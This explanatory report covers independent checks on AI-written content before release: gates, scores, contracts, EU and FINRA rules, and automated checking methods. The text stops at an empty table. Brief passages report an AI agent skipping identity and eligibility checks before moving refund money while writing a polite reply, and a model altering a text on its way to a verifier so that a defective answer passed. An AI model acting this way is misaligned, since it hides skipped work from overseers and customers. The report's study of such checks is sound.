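# Independent Validation of AI-Generated Content Before Release: Approval Gates, Confidence Scores and Audit Trails

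## What it means to validate AI content before release

Validating AI-generated content before release means holding back what an AI system writes until a separate checker has examined it. The content may be a reply to a customer, a summary of a case file or a report to a regulator. The AI system is called the generator. The separate checker, called the validator, may be a person, a service or a program. A release gate is a point in the workflow that content cannot pass without approval. It is meant to stop defects such as false claims, harmful instructions, rule violations and dangerous omissions. Many validators also return a confidence score, a number meant to estimate how likely the content is to be acceptable.

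*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows that a company may have to pay for one wrong chatbot answer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that a customer could claim the reduced rate after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36, applied for the discount, and did not receive it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal disagreed, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay $812.02. Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it was, so the case is poor evidence about language models. It is still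 the standard reference. *Courts to Companies* (PYMNTS, 2026), for example, dates companies' legal exposure for invented chatbot policies to this ruling.

### One answer's path through a gate

Suppose an airline now gives the same job to a large language model and adds an approval gate to check its replies before they are sent. A customer asks whether she can claim the reduced fare after her flight. The model drafts a friendly reply saying she can claim it within 90 days, but the airline's policy doesn't allow claims after the flight.

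The airline's software holds the draft and sends it to the validator with the customer's question and the current policy page. The validator can be a hosted service, such as the one Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* describes how an application can submit any text for assessment before showing the result to a user, without calling the model that wrote the text.

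The validator compares the draft with the policy page, finds a conflict and returns a score of, say, 0.30. The score alone does not determine whether the draft is released. According to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, the service returns a number between 0 and 1 for each check but does not block or pass anything. The customer's own code has to do that, usually with a threshold, the score at or above which an item goes out without further review. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) studies this arrangement, in which a system acts on answers above the threshold and routes the rest to review. If the airline's threshold is 0.90, the refund draft goes to a member of staff. The airline would have to measure whether answers scored 0.90 are right nine times in ten (calibration) and whether sound answers score higher than defective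 ones (discrimination).

An item's approval status is the decision made about it. AWS's *API runtime ApplyGuardrail* returns one of two actions, "NONE" or "GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED", with a reason and details of the assessment. Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, use four statuses: promote, manual review, block and not evaluable. The last is important because a validator can time out or return a score that is not a number. Recording that failure as a zero makes it look like a terrible answer, and recording it as a pass releases an unchecked answer. Zeloni and colleagues therefore never count missing evidence as approval.

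After the member of staff at the airline corrects and approves the draft, a later step might shorten it or change its tone, so the application publishes a different version from the one approved. To prevent this, Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication*, separate the judgement that an answer is good from the permission to publish a particular text. At approval, the system issues a receipt containing a hash of the text, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes. The publishing step rejects any text whose hash differs. An approval can also become outdated. If the airline changes its bereavement policy overnight, the answer approved yesterday is wrong today even though its text hasn't changed.

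Finally, the software adds an entry to the audit trail, an ordered record of each text, its validator, the rules the validator applied and the result.

### What item validation is not

People use much the same vocabulary for testing a model before launch. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines AI evaluation as the empirical assessment of models and systems, through methods such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) and capability benchmarks. Certification is a related formal process. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, describes it as an independent body's statement that a system has met criteria set in advance, and discusses licences as a form of mandatory certification before release. These procedures can show that a model is usually accurate, or that it resists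 certain attacks. They end before the customer asks her question, so a model that passed all of them can still give her a made-up refund window.

Software engineers also use the term "release gate", for a check on a new version of a system. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, ran successive builds of a marketing assistant against a bank of test scenarios that grew from 59 to 133, and each build was marked promote, hold or rollback. To be promoted, a build had to cite evidence in at least 80% of the tests that called for it, among other conditions. A build could therefore pass with evidence missing from one in five of those answers. That may be a sensible standard for a build, but it doesn't show which future answers will lack evidence. *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (2026), on language models in fraud and money-laundering investigations, explicitly places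 its quality gate outside the path that live answers take.

Moderation happens after publication, when a complaint or a filter prompts the publisher to remove or correct what people have already seen. Air Canada did something similar. Moffatt flew in November 2022, and in February 2023 a representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and told him the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

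### Kinds of defect

"Is this answer acceptable?" bundles together several questions, and a validator that answers one of them may be blind to the others.

An answer is false if it misstates the facts, as the 90-day promise did. It is unsupported if nothing in the source it cites, or in the material the generator received, backs it up. Support of this kind is called groundedness. False and unsupported answers overlap less than one would expect. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) split 2,760 replies that human operators had written to customers of a referral programme into 8,680 factual claims. An AI checker could fully verify only 74.8% of them against the knowledge base and the recorded results of database look-ups. About half of the unresolved claims concerned customer records that were missing or incomplete in the material available to the checker,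 so the share it could not fully verify is not the operators' error rate. A strict groundedness check would have stopped many true statements. Such a check can also pass a false claim that matches an out-of-date policy page.

Harmful content, such as abuse, dangerous instructions or another customer's personal data, is a separate problem. The checks AWS lists for its score-only service include content filters, detection of prompt attacks and filters for sensitive information. Those checks would not flag the false refund promise, because it contains no insult, attack or personal data.

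Accurate content can still be unlawful or break the organisation's own rules. If an airline's refund policy breached consumer law, a faithful summary of that policy would still get the airline into trouble. Stoianov and colleagues encountered a milder case, in which an answer told an invited customer what bonus the person inviting them would receive. The rule forbade mentioning the bonus, even if the figure was correct.

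Incomplete answers are perhaps the hardest to catch, because checking the claims in a text does not reveal the ones that are missing. Assessors in the same project flagged answers that left out when a bonus would be paid. Moffatt's case also contains an omission, this one by a person. Moffatt telephoned Air Canada on the day of the first booking and learned the approximate fare, but there was no evidence that the representative mentioned whether a later claim was possible.

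Completeness and support can conflict. Stoianov and colleagues trained versions of their agent with different rewards. When they rewarded only coverage of the operators' verified claims, an automated judge flagged 76.7% of the agent's text answers for unsupported or distorted statements or breaches of a response rule. When they rewarded only factual precision, that figure fell to 24.8%, but the share of outcomes that addressed the customer's need also fell, from 86.8% to 61.8%.

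Maiorano compared the structural checks in the marketing assistant's gate with an LLM judge, a large language model asked to assess the content, on 60 cases. Agreement was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The structural checks caught slow responses and wrongly routed requests, which can't be seen in the text, while the judge caught poor content that the structural checks had let through. The sample is small, but this difference in what they catch is a convincing explanation for the low agreement.

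Validating a generator that can also act involves checking its actions as well as its final text. *trajectory-judge* (2026) examines what LLM judges miss when they see only the outcome of an AI agent's work. Its agent handles refunds for an online retailer under eight rules, which include verifying the customer's identity before acting on the order and confirming eligibility before moving money. An agent can skip both steps and still write a polite and correct closing message.

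### Counting what a gate stops

Suppose 100 draft answers reach the airline's gate and 10 of them are defective.

| | Gate stops it | Gate releases it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Sound | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of items reaching the gate that are defective (here 10 of 100, or 10%). The catch rate is the share of defective items that the gate stops (8 of 10, or 80%). The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that it stops (9 of 90, or 10%). The escape rate is the share of released items that are defective (2 of 83, or about 2.4%). If every stopped item goes to a person, the review burden is 17% and coverage, the share released without human review, is 83%.

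It is easy to confuse the escape rate with the share of defects that get through. Two of the ten defects got through, which is 20%, but a customer who receives an answer faces a risk of 2.4%. With base rate b, catch rate c and false alarm rate a, the relation is

escape rate = b(1 − c) / [b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − a)].

Alpay and Alpay derive the same identity in other symbols. Its result depends heavily on the base rate of defects. If the same validator checks 1,000 answers of which only 10 are defective, it still stops 8 and releases 2, but it now also stops 99 sound answers and releases 891. The escape rate falls to about 0.2% even though the validator has not improved, and staff have to open 107 stopped answers to find the 8 defective ones.

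The base rate also depends on what the organisation counts as a defect, so it is quite different for a gate that checks for any error and one that checks only for critical errors. Experts who reviewed Stoianov and colleagues' live agent found at least one error in 9.3% of interactions, while a separate review found critical errors in 0.7% of conversation segments.

Real validators can do much worse than the one in the table. Alpay and Alpay took 900 AI-written answers in which human annotators had marked unsupported passages; 302 had at least one. A checker built on Ministral 14B, a small language model, assessed each answer on several points at once, including grounding and whether it met the request. It released 291 of the 302, a catch rate under 4%. Because it also stopped 4.8% of the sound answers, the escape rate was 33.8%, compared with 33.6% with no gate. When the same model was asked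 only whether the evidence supported every factual assertion, it released 41 of the 302. The escape rate fell to 9.3%, but the checker also stopped a third of the sound answers.

### Four meanings of "independent"

In its weakest sense, "independent" means only that another model, or another run of the same model, does the checking. Even that is more than self-review. When Stoianov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 criticise and revise its own drafts, the share of flagged answers fell from 17.5% to 15.8%. But a second check by the same model may repeat the first mistake. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had eight set-ups of GPT-4o sort 1,200 parliamentary questions by topic. On 191 questions, all eight chose the same label and human coders had chosen a different one. The humans may have been wrong on some of these, but eight matching answers from one model are still not eight independent pieces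 of evidence.

A separate team is a stronger safeguard, and software engineering has decades of experience with this approach. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) divides independence into technical, managerial and financial. Technical independence requires checkers who took no part in the development and who form their own understanding of the problem. Managerial independence lets them choose what to examine and how, and financial independence means the developers do not control their budget. A checking team inside the developer's company can have some technical and managerial independence, but the Council considered such a team prone to errors of omission because it shares the developers' environment and culture. In the airline's case, a colleague who also believes in the 90-day rule will approve the 90-day answer.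 NASA's current handbook entry, *SWE-141*, requires all three kinds of independence and excludes any company associated with the developer.

An outside validator can also have reasons to approve content. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, compared audits with unannounced repeat measurements and found that 29% falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. For a random half of 473 plants, they and the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool, rechecked a sample of their readings and, in the second year, tied pay to accuracy. False passes became 80% less likely. The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show which of them caused the improvement, and pollution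 readings differ from chatbot answers. Still, a validator chosen and paid by a client that wants its content released is in a similar position to the auditors the plants hired.

In the strictest sense, an independent validator has no stake in whether the content is approved. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for audits of leading AI companies, would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they audit and would require others involved to disclose theirs. Adan and colleagues add that evaluators must also be free of undue influence from whoever supplies their infrastructure. A validation firm that rents its model from the developer of the model that generated the content may fail that test even if it owns no shares in the developer.

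### Three meanings of "contract"

The parties to a commercial agreement settle what the validator will check, how quickly, for what fee, and who pays for mistakes. A party can rely on those terms in a dispute only if it can produce them. Air Canada cited conditions in its tariff but did not give the tribunal the relevant text, and its contractual defence failed.

Machine-readable rules can specify what a piece of software may accept or return. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) applies this idea to programs that call language models and distinguishes rules by what can make them fail. An instruction in the prompt, such as "never promise a refund outside the policy", fails whenever the model errs, because nobody verifies the result. Code that rejects any reply naming a claim period absent from the policy table fails only if it has a bug. If the model has no tool for issuing refunds, it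 cannot issue one, whatever it writes.

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers. It runs as written and records its results publicly. It can name a validator, accept only that validator's score and mark the item as approved when the score reaches the threshold. An airline could use all three kinds of contract for one refund answer, but meeting the terms of one does not ensure that the others do their job. The validator could deliver its score on time, as the commercial agreement requires, and the smart contract could record an approval, but the customer could still read about a 90-day window because nobody wrote an output rule on claim periods.

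## Who validates, under what contract and under what law

Organisations can buy an outside check on AI-written content from a software company or from a firm of human reviewers. In some trades a regulator decides which professional must approve it. The choice of validator affects what is checked and how quickly, but it has less effect on who pays when an approved answer is wrong, which is usually the organisation that published it.

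### What is on the market

Hosted checking services, like the one in the airline example, suit high volumes. AWS sells its checks through Amazon Bedrock, where it also sells access to language models, so one supplier can provide both the generator and the validator.

Other sellers check whole documents. Elevated Signal's *Verification-as-a-Service* offers to check AI-written reports and marketing copy with a set of AI agents that look for a source for each claim. The client gets the document back, normally within 24 hours, with every claim marked as verified, partially verified, unverifiable or contradicted. Elevated Signal also issues verified documents with a "trust certification" that the client can show to investors or regulators. The company compares itself to an independent auditor and advertises that it catches every hallucination (a made-up fact or citation), but it gives no measured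 catch rate.

Firms of human reviewers offer slower and more varied services. ProEdit's *AI Content Review and Validation Services* separates editorial review, which covers clarity, tone and structure, from content validation, which compares important claims with approved sources. A buyer needs to know which it has ordered, because an editor hired only for editorial review could improve the wording of a false refund promise without correcting it. ProEdit can also supply notes on the sources its reviewers used and a list of questions they could not settle.

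The client normally supplies the approved sources, so the check depends on those sources being right. ProEdit also states that it does not replace the client's accountable decision-makers, so someone at the client still has to approve the text its reviewers prepare. ProEdit argues that running AI content through a second AI tool does not create independent human judgement. It has a commercial reason to think so, as Elevated Signal does to think the opposite.

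Regulators sometimes require approval from a person with a particular qualification. At a US securities firm, that person is a registered principal, a supervisor registered with the industry's regulator. The principal is part of the firm, so this separate check is still internal.

### What a hosted service promises

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* covers uptime, the share of requests that the service handles without an error. If monthly uptime falls below 99.9%, the customer can claim a credit worth 10% of that month's Bedrock charges in the affected region. The credit rises to 25% if uptime is below 99% and to 100% if it is below 95%. AWS applies the credit to future bills rather than paying it in cash.

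Suppose the airline spends $500 a month on Bedrock and the service goes down for seven hours. Uptime for a 30-day month is then just over 99%, so the airline can claim $50. If its software treats a missing check as an approval, every reply written in those seven hours goes out unchecked.

A wrong approval does not earn even the $50 credit. AWS counts a request as failed only if it returns a 500 error, which indicates a server fault. Under the agreement, a validator that approves the false 90-day promise and responds normally has worked. AWS promises no response time or catch rate in this document, and it makes the credit the customer's only remedy for "unavailability, non-performance, or other failure" unless another agreement provides otherwise. The document dates from October 2023 and does not mention Guardrails, the Bedrock feature that does the checking. It measures availability by calls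 to the interfaces for Bedrock's models, so it is unclear whether a call that only checks a text counts. A customer that relies on the gate would do well to get an answer from AWS in writing.

AWS's Responsible AI Policy makes customers and their end users responsible for "all decisions made, advice given, actions taken" on the basis of its AI services. Customers who use those services for consequential decisions, such as lending, hiring or medical advice, must add their own suitable human oversight and testing. Under the terms for Anthropic's models in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, the customer decides where human review is appropriate before using or sharing an output. The terms also require the customer to warn its users not to rely on factual statements without checking them independently.

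AWS does agree to cover one kind of loss. Under its May 2026 service terms, it will defend a customer against claims that the output of certain AWS services infringes someone's intellectual property, and it will pay the judgment or settlement without a cap. The customer can lose this protection if it doesn't turn on the available filters or keep enough records to show that it qualifies. A passenger who paid full fare because of a false answer has no intellectual property claim, so these terms do not protect the airline against her claim.

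The cap on other losses is much lower. ConductAtlas, a site that collects companies' terms, quotes a clause from AWS's customer agreement that limits either side's total liability to what the customer paid for the relevant service over the previous 12 months. The airline pays $500 a month, so the cap would be $6,000. It would first have to show that AWS was liable, which is difficult when AWS never promised that the check would be right.

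Suppliers have a fair reason for not promising a catch rate. The rate depends on what the customer counts as a defect and what kind of text the customer sends, and the supplier controls neither. The two sides could still agree on a fixed test set and a minimum score on it, to be measured again whenever the supplier changes its model. The promise would cover only the test set, but the customer could enforce it.

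### Who answers to the customer

Jake Moffatt's claim against Air Canada tested whether a company is liable when its chatbot gives a customer wrong information. The airline in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called a remarkable submission. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. Air Canada also argued that the correct rule was on another page, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another.

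An outside validator would probably not have changed who paid Moffatt, because he dealt only with Air Canada. If a validator had approved the 90-day answer, Moffatt would still have claimed against the airline, which would then have had to recover the money from the validator under their contract. Under terms like Amazon's, the airline would have recovered little or nothing.

A gate might also have helped the airline defend itself. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which depends on whether the company took reasonable care, and records of a working gate would have been some evidence of that care. The tribunal did not have to decide how much checking is enough, because Air Canada offered no evidence of any. It also did not consider a warning of the kind that Anthropic's terms require. Its impatience with the idea that customers should double-check suggests that a general disclaimer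 would not have helped much, but a small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and another tribunal could see it differently.

FINRA, which regulates US securities firms, also states in *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) that firms are responsible for their communications whether a human or an AI system generated them.

### The European exemption for reviewed text

EU law gives publishers a direct incentive to have AI-written text reviewed. Article 50(4) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires an organisation to label AI-generated or AI-altered text that it publishes to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The organisation can omit the label if the text has had human review or editorial control, and a person or company also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual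 turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

A later amendment, the AI Omnibus, moved the duties in Article 50(2) to 2 December 2026, according to *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*, a briefing by the law firm Reed Smith. Those duties require makers of AI systems to put machine-readable marks in their output. The European Commission limits the extra time to systems already on the market before 2 August. Publishers got no extension for labelling text.

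In guidelines dated 20 July 2026, the European Commission (2026) defines human review for this exemption as the deliberate examination of a text's substance by one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The review must at least include fact-checking. Editorial control means that someone, such as an editor-in-chief, has the authority to approve, change or reject the text based on its substance, and uses it. A spelling check does not qualify, and neither does an editorial policy that exists only on paper or a quick approval by someone who has not engaged with the content.

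Automated review does not qualify either, so a publisher can use an automated validator to reduce errors but not to avoid the label. In the earlier example of 100 draft answers, the gate released 83 without human inspection. If those had been news items on a public website, all 83 would have needed a label, however accurate the validator was. The 17 that went to staff could have been published without a label, but only if the staff had checked the facts.

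The European Commission also treats the exemption as void if an AI system substantively changes the text after sign-off. A publisher that uses a model to shorten an approved article for its home page therefore has to label the short version or review it again. Alpay and Alpay's hashed receipts would detect such a change, but they would also reject a text in which only a comma had been corrected, even though that correction presumably would not void the exemption.

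An organisation can review its own content. The Commission's examples of adequate review include internal peer review of a research centre's blog, an official's approval of a public safety warning, and a check of a listed company's sustainability report by its own compliance staff. The definition does not stop a publisher from hiring a firm like ProEdit to do the reading. But a person or company must still hold ultimate legal responsibility for publication, and the guidelines call for their identity and contact details to be easy for the public to find.

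Much AI-written text falls outside the rule. Text counts as published only if a fairly large and indefinite number of unrelated people can read it. The Commission says, for example, that a chatbot's news summary is not covered if only the user who asked for it can see it. The airline's reply about a refund is also not covered, nor is a consultant's AI-assisted advice to a client, even though the client could lose far more money from a mistake than the airline's customer. The rule protects readers from being misled about where public information comes from, so its scope does not depend on the size of the possible loss.

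A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, gives publishers a recognised way to show compliance. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed it as adequate. The Commission says supervisors will concentrate on whether signatories follow the code. Organisations that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance by their own means, should compare their measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information.

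In *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act* (2026), the Swedish and Norwegian unions of journalists argued that an early draft of the code set requirements for procedures and documentation around human review that would be hard to carry out in practice. They also raised the constitutional protection of the press. Their objection has merit because an authority that can demand proof of editorial control gains a view into editorial decisions. The July guidelines partly address this by letting media organisations rely on their existing editorial processes. An organisation without established editorial processes, such as a company publishing its first AI-written sustainability report, has more to prove.

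### Approval before use in US finance

The European rule lets a publisher choose between a review and a label, but US firms that buy and sell securities for the public must review most of what they send to ordinary investors. FINRA, their self-regulatory organisation, sets the requirement in *2210. Communications with the Public*. A "retail communication" is written material that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. A qualified registered principal of the firm must approve each one before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA, whichever comes first. The firm must keep a copy with the principal's name and the date of approval.

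The rule does not require advance approval for posts in an interactive online forum, or for material that makes no recommendation and promotes nothing the firm sells. A firm can also reuse another firm's material without a fresh approval if FINRA's staff have stated in a letter that it appears to meet the standards and the firm reusing it has not materially altered it.

A chatbot's answer to one investor is ordinarily correspondence, which the firm must supervise but need not approve beforehand. If the firm sends the same paragraph to 26 investors in a month, a principal may have to approve it first. FINRA acknowledges that firms find this requirement hard to apply to AI-generated material, partly because it depends on whether the text is promotional and how widely it is distributed, and partly because AI produces so much text so quickly.

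In a few cases, an outside party has a role before release. For one year, new member firms must file widely distributed retail material with FINRA's Advertising Regulation Department at least ten business days before first use. Firms must also file in advance any material on security futures, and any fund material containing performance rankings created by the fund or a party connected to it. They cannot use this material until they have made any changes the Department specifies, so the Department controls its release. Most other filings are due within ten business days after first use, when investors have already seen the material.

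Those filings are rare evidence of how well approval by a qualified insider works. A principal must approve every communication before the firm files it, so any problem the Department's staff find has already got past the firm's own approver. FINRA published the results for 2023 to 2025.

| Retail communications filed with FINRA | Number | Share noncompliant |
|---|---|---|
| Filed after first use | 172,898 | 10% |
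| Filed before first use | 4,501 | 24% |
| – from firms in their first year | 1,295 | 69% |
| – fund rankings and comparisons | 1,315 | 13% |

Principals had therefore approved about 17,000 communications that were already in front of investors when FINRA's staff judged them noncompliant. New firms account for roughly four-fifths of the noncompliant material in the pre-use group. These figures are a limited measure of human review because firms have to file only certain kinds of material, and "noncompliant" can cover anything from a false claim to a missing disclosure. Most importantly, nobody counted the drafts that principals rejected, so the 10% escape rate for these filings cannot be used to calculate the principals' catch rate.

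FINRA now wants to drop the universal requirement. Under its July 2026 proposal, each firm would write its own procedures for deciding which retail communications need a principal's approval before use. The firm would consider factors such as the product's complexity, whether the text makes a recommendation or contains performance data, and whether reviewers have found problems with similar material before. A firm that did not review everything in advance would have to train its staff and monitor what they send. FINRA reports that commenters found mandatory approval by a principal inconsistent with the extensive use of AI to review or approve communications. For AI-generated material, a firm could take into account the experience of the people who supervise or validate the AI tool, which would move some of the checking from the individual text to the system that produces it.

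FINRA expects no material loss of investor protection, since content standards would stay the same and firms would remain fully responsible for meeting them. Its figures do not show whether this is right, because a 10% failure rate after compulsory approval could mean that approval achieves little or that the rate would be much worse without it. The difference between new firms and the rest supports concentrating review where the risk is highest. The proposal keeps early filing for new firms and tightens it by starting the one-year requirement at a firm's first filing.

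Comments on the proposal closed on 11 September 2026. *Sean Mannello Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* supports it from the perspective of an advertising supervisor who would like to spend review time where it does the most good. *Sarthak Gupta Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* argues that the debate should instead be about whether a firm can demonstrate control over the system producing the content. Gupta's test is attractive for a chatbot that writes thousands of answers a day, though it does not check any single answer.

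Almazora (2026), in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*, reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator that oversees FINRA, had already approved a separate amendment to Rule 2210 in October that lets firms show projected returns to suitable audiences. Many firms pass on projections prepared by fund managers. FINRA expects these firms to assess the source and whether the available information supports the projection, but does not generally expect them to verify every assumption. A firm that publishes an outside validator's verdict on AI-written text might reasonably expect similar treatment, in which it must assess the verdict but need not redo the validation.

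### When the client picks and pays the validator

Since neither rule normally requires an outsider, most outside validators work for the organisation that wants its content released. The Gujarat pollution audits showed that this arrangement can fail badly. Some features of content validation could increase the pressure on validators to approve.

The airline notices whenever the validator stops a sound reply, because a member of staff has to open it that day and finds nothing wrong. If the validator releases a false reply, the airline may hear about it months later from an angry customer, or never. A validator that hopes to renew its contract therefore has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody at the airline asks it to be. A client can also send the same text to two validators and disclose only the better result.

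The pressure to approve differs by type of service. A hosted service that charges for each check earns the same fee whatever the result, so it gains nothing directly from approving an item. But the customer sets the threshold and can relax the gate itself. The conflict of interest is stronger when the client is buying the approval, such as a certificate to show investors, because a client who pays for a certificate and does not get one is unlikely to come back.

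**Accreditation** would have an independent body test validators and approve those that meet a standard. NTIA considered something similar for AI systems and thought that a voluntary certification scheme could help buyers navigate the market if it was rigorous and independent enough. Commenters had told the agency that compulsory licensing would protect established companies against newcomers, and one warned that it could delay even the correction of errors in products already released. Both objections apply to small validation firms. A hosted validator may also run on a model that its supplier replaces every few months, and a certificate for the old version is weak evidence about the new one. And if validators pay the accrediting body and can choose between several, that body has the same conflict of interest as the validators.

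**Assigned validators** would take the choice away from the client, as the Gujarat experiment did. FINRA's advance review is similar, since a firm cannot choose a more lenient department. FINRA's staff took an average of 40 business days to review material filed before use in 2023 and 17 in 2025. Even 17 days is too long for a reply to a customer, though a fund advertisement can perhaps wait that long. An assigned automated service would be faster, but it would need the client's current policies and often its customers' data, which companies will not give to a randomly chosen validator without strict terms.

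In a more practical version, the client's validator still runs the approval gate, and an assigned outsider rechecks a random sample afterwards. FINRA can already demand a firm's communications for spot checks. Rechecking cannot recall an answer that a customer has read, but it works at any volume and makes a validator's leniency easier to detect.

**Published error rates** would help buyers compare validators, which now disclose little, but a crude figure could mislead them. In FINRA's data, principals working under the same rule approved material that was 69% noncompliant at new firms and 13% noncompliant in the fund-ranking group. Some of that gap may come from inexperienced principals, but some surely comes from worse drafts. A validator with many inexperienced clients would therefore publish a higher escape rate than an equally good competitor with careful clients, and could lower its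 rate by turning difficult clients away. Catch rates are fairer because they do not depend directly on how many defects arrive. To measure a catch rate, someone has to know where the defects are, and it should be someone other than the validator.

Tying pay to accuracy runs into the same difficulty. A bonus for every defect found gives the validator a reason to flag sound text, while a deduction for every false alarm gives it a reason to be lenient again. The Gujarat experiment could reward accuracy because a second team had measured the same chimneys. A reviewer can check an answer about refunds against the policy page, but two competent reviewers may disagree about whether a market forecast or a summary of a long case file has a defect at all.

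## How automated validators check a text

An automated validator checks a text against a reference, such as fixed rules, a policy written in formal logic, a list of harms, a source document or a rubric. It misses any defect that this comparison does not reveal.

Suppose the airline's policy page says that its bereavement fare is 20% below the standard fare and covers domestic and international flights. Customers must apply before they travel and send a copy of the death certificate. A customer asks about an $800 international ticket, and the generator drafts this reply:

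> I'm sorry for your loss. Our bereavement fare is 20% below the standard fare, so your $800 ticket would cost $620. The fare is available on international flights, and you can claim it up to 90 days after you travel.

The draft reply has four defects. It gives the wrong discounted price, which should be $640, it says customers can claim after travelling when they cannot, and it doesn't mention the death certificate. Its statement about international flights matches the policy page, but nobody updated that page after the airline withdrew the fare from international routes last week.

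### Format and rule checks

A rule check is ordinary code. It takes the draft and a list of rules, such as a maximum length, banned phrases or a required date format, and reports which rules the draft breaks. It is fast, and the same text always gets the same result.

Some rule checks also test numbers. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), a paper from the software company FlowX, describes one that extracts values from a draft, looks for exact or close matches in the source and tests the arithmetic. Such a check could recompute the airline's discount and stop the draft because of the $620 figure. It could also flag "90 days", because that figure isn't on the policy page. If the draft had said only "you can claim it after you travel", the check would have no number to match and would miss the false promise.

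A rule can even catch the missing death certificate, provided someone has already required the words "death certificate" in every reply about bereavement fares. That rule would also block a correct reply that asked for "proof of death".

Simple patterns have performed poorly in tests. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) reports that pattern matching detected 35% of the made-up statements in AI agents' responses, but the paper promotes a rival method, so there was little incentive to write good patterns. Red Hat's *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026) tested two checks on users' prompts rather than AI-written text. A set of patterns blocked 16.5% of the prompts it should have blocked, while a small trained classifier blocked 82.3%. Both let through about 97% of the acceptable prompts. The patterns took about 14 milliseconds per prompt and the classifier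 about 45, so Red Hat suggests reserving patterns for narrow, well-defined conditions.

### Policies translated into formal logic

Writing code for every rule in a long policy takes time, so some validators use a language model to translate the policy into formal rules, each with a plain-language version beside it. *VERAFI* (2025) describes this approach and names Amazon Bedrock's Automated Reasoning checks as a commercial example. When a draft arrives, a model extracts its statements and expresses them in the same vocabulary as the rules. A program called a solver then checks whether the statements and the rules can all be true together.

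For the airline, one rule might be

valid claim → application date < departure date.

The draft says a claim is valid if the application is made up to 90 days after departure. The rules don't allow this, so the validator rejects the draft and identifies the rule it breaks. It can also reject the price, because 0.8 × $800 is $640, not $620. The statement about international flights passes because the validator's rules come from the same outdated page as the statement.

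A validator that checks only for contradictions won't catch the missing death certificate requirement, because "you can claim it" is true for customers who have a certificate. A stricter validator, which requires every statement to follow from the policy, would reject the answer because a customer without a certificate can't claim. It would also reject many short answers that leave out a condition irrelevant to the customer.

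The solver's reasoning is reliable, but the translation may not be. *interwhen* (2026) has a language model write a checking program for each rule in a policy. It aims for soundness (each program's result matches its rule on every input) and completeness (every rule has a program). The model also writes a machine-checked proof that the program agrees with a formal specification. But a language model writes the specification too. If it mistranslated "apply before they travel" as a condition for domestic flights only, the proof would still succeed and the validator would approve the 90-day promise.

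*FOL-Proof* (2026) notes that language models frequently mistranslate sentences into logic, and that a well-formed formula may differ in meaning from the original sentence. To address this, its method compares the model's formula with one produced by a fixed procedure, and abstains if it cannot determine whether the two are equivalent.

Errors can also arise when a model passes the draft to the checker. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) reports 23 cases in which GPT-4.1 altered a text while passing it to the verifier. The altered text followed the instructions and the original did not, so the verifier approved a defective answer. The paper's method still made far fewer errors than the other GPT-4.1-based verifiers in the comparison, each of which had an error rate of around 10% for either wrong approvals or wrong rejections. GPT-4.1 on its own had trouble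 even counting words.

*Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) found that formal logic brought clear gains for objective policies but limited ones for subjective policies, because the model extracted the facts wrongly there. A model can easily extract an application date, but it has to judge whether a message is meant to cause harm, and a solver can't correct that judgement if it's wrong.

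### Harm classifiers

A harm classifier takes in a text, often with the request that prompted it, and sorts it into fixed categories such as self-harm, hate speech or sexual content. It returns a label, a score for each category, or both. The airline's draft would pass this check. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that these classifiers are easy to update and add to an existing system, but their fixed categories and limited training data can leave gaps, especially for subtle harms and languages other than English.

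*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) provides the best independent evidence on these classifiers. None of the three researchers works for a seller of such systems. They tested 23 systems on 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless AI responses. Some of the systems were specialised classifiers, and others were general language models given a one-line instruction to label the text.

| System | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
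|---|---|---|
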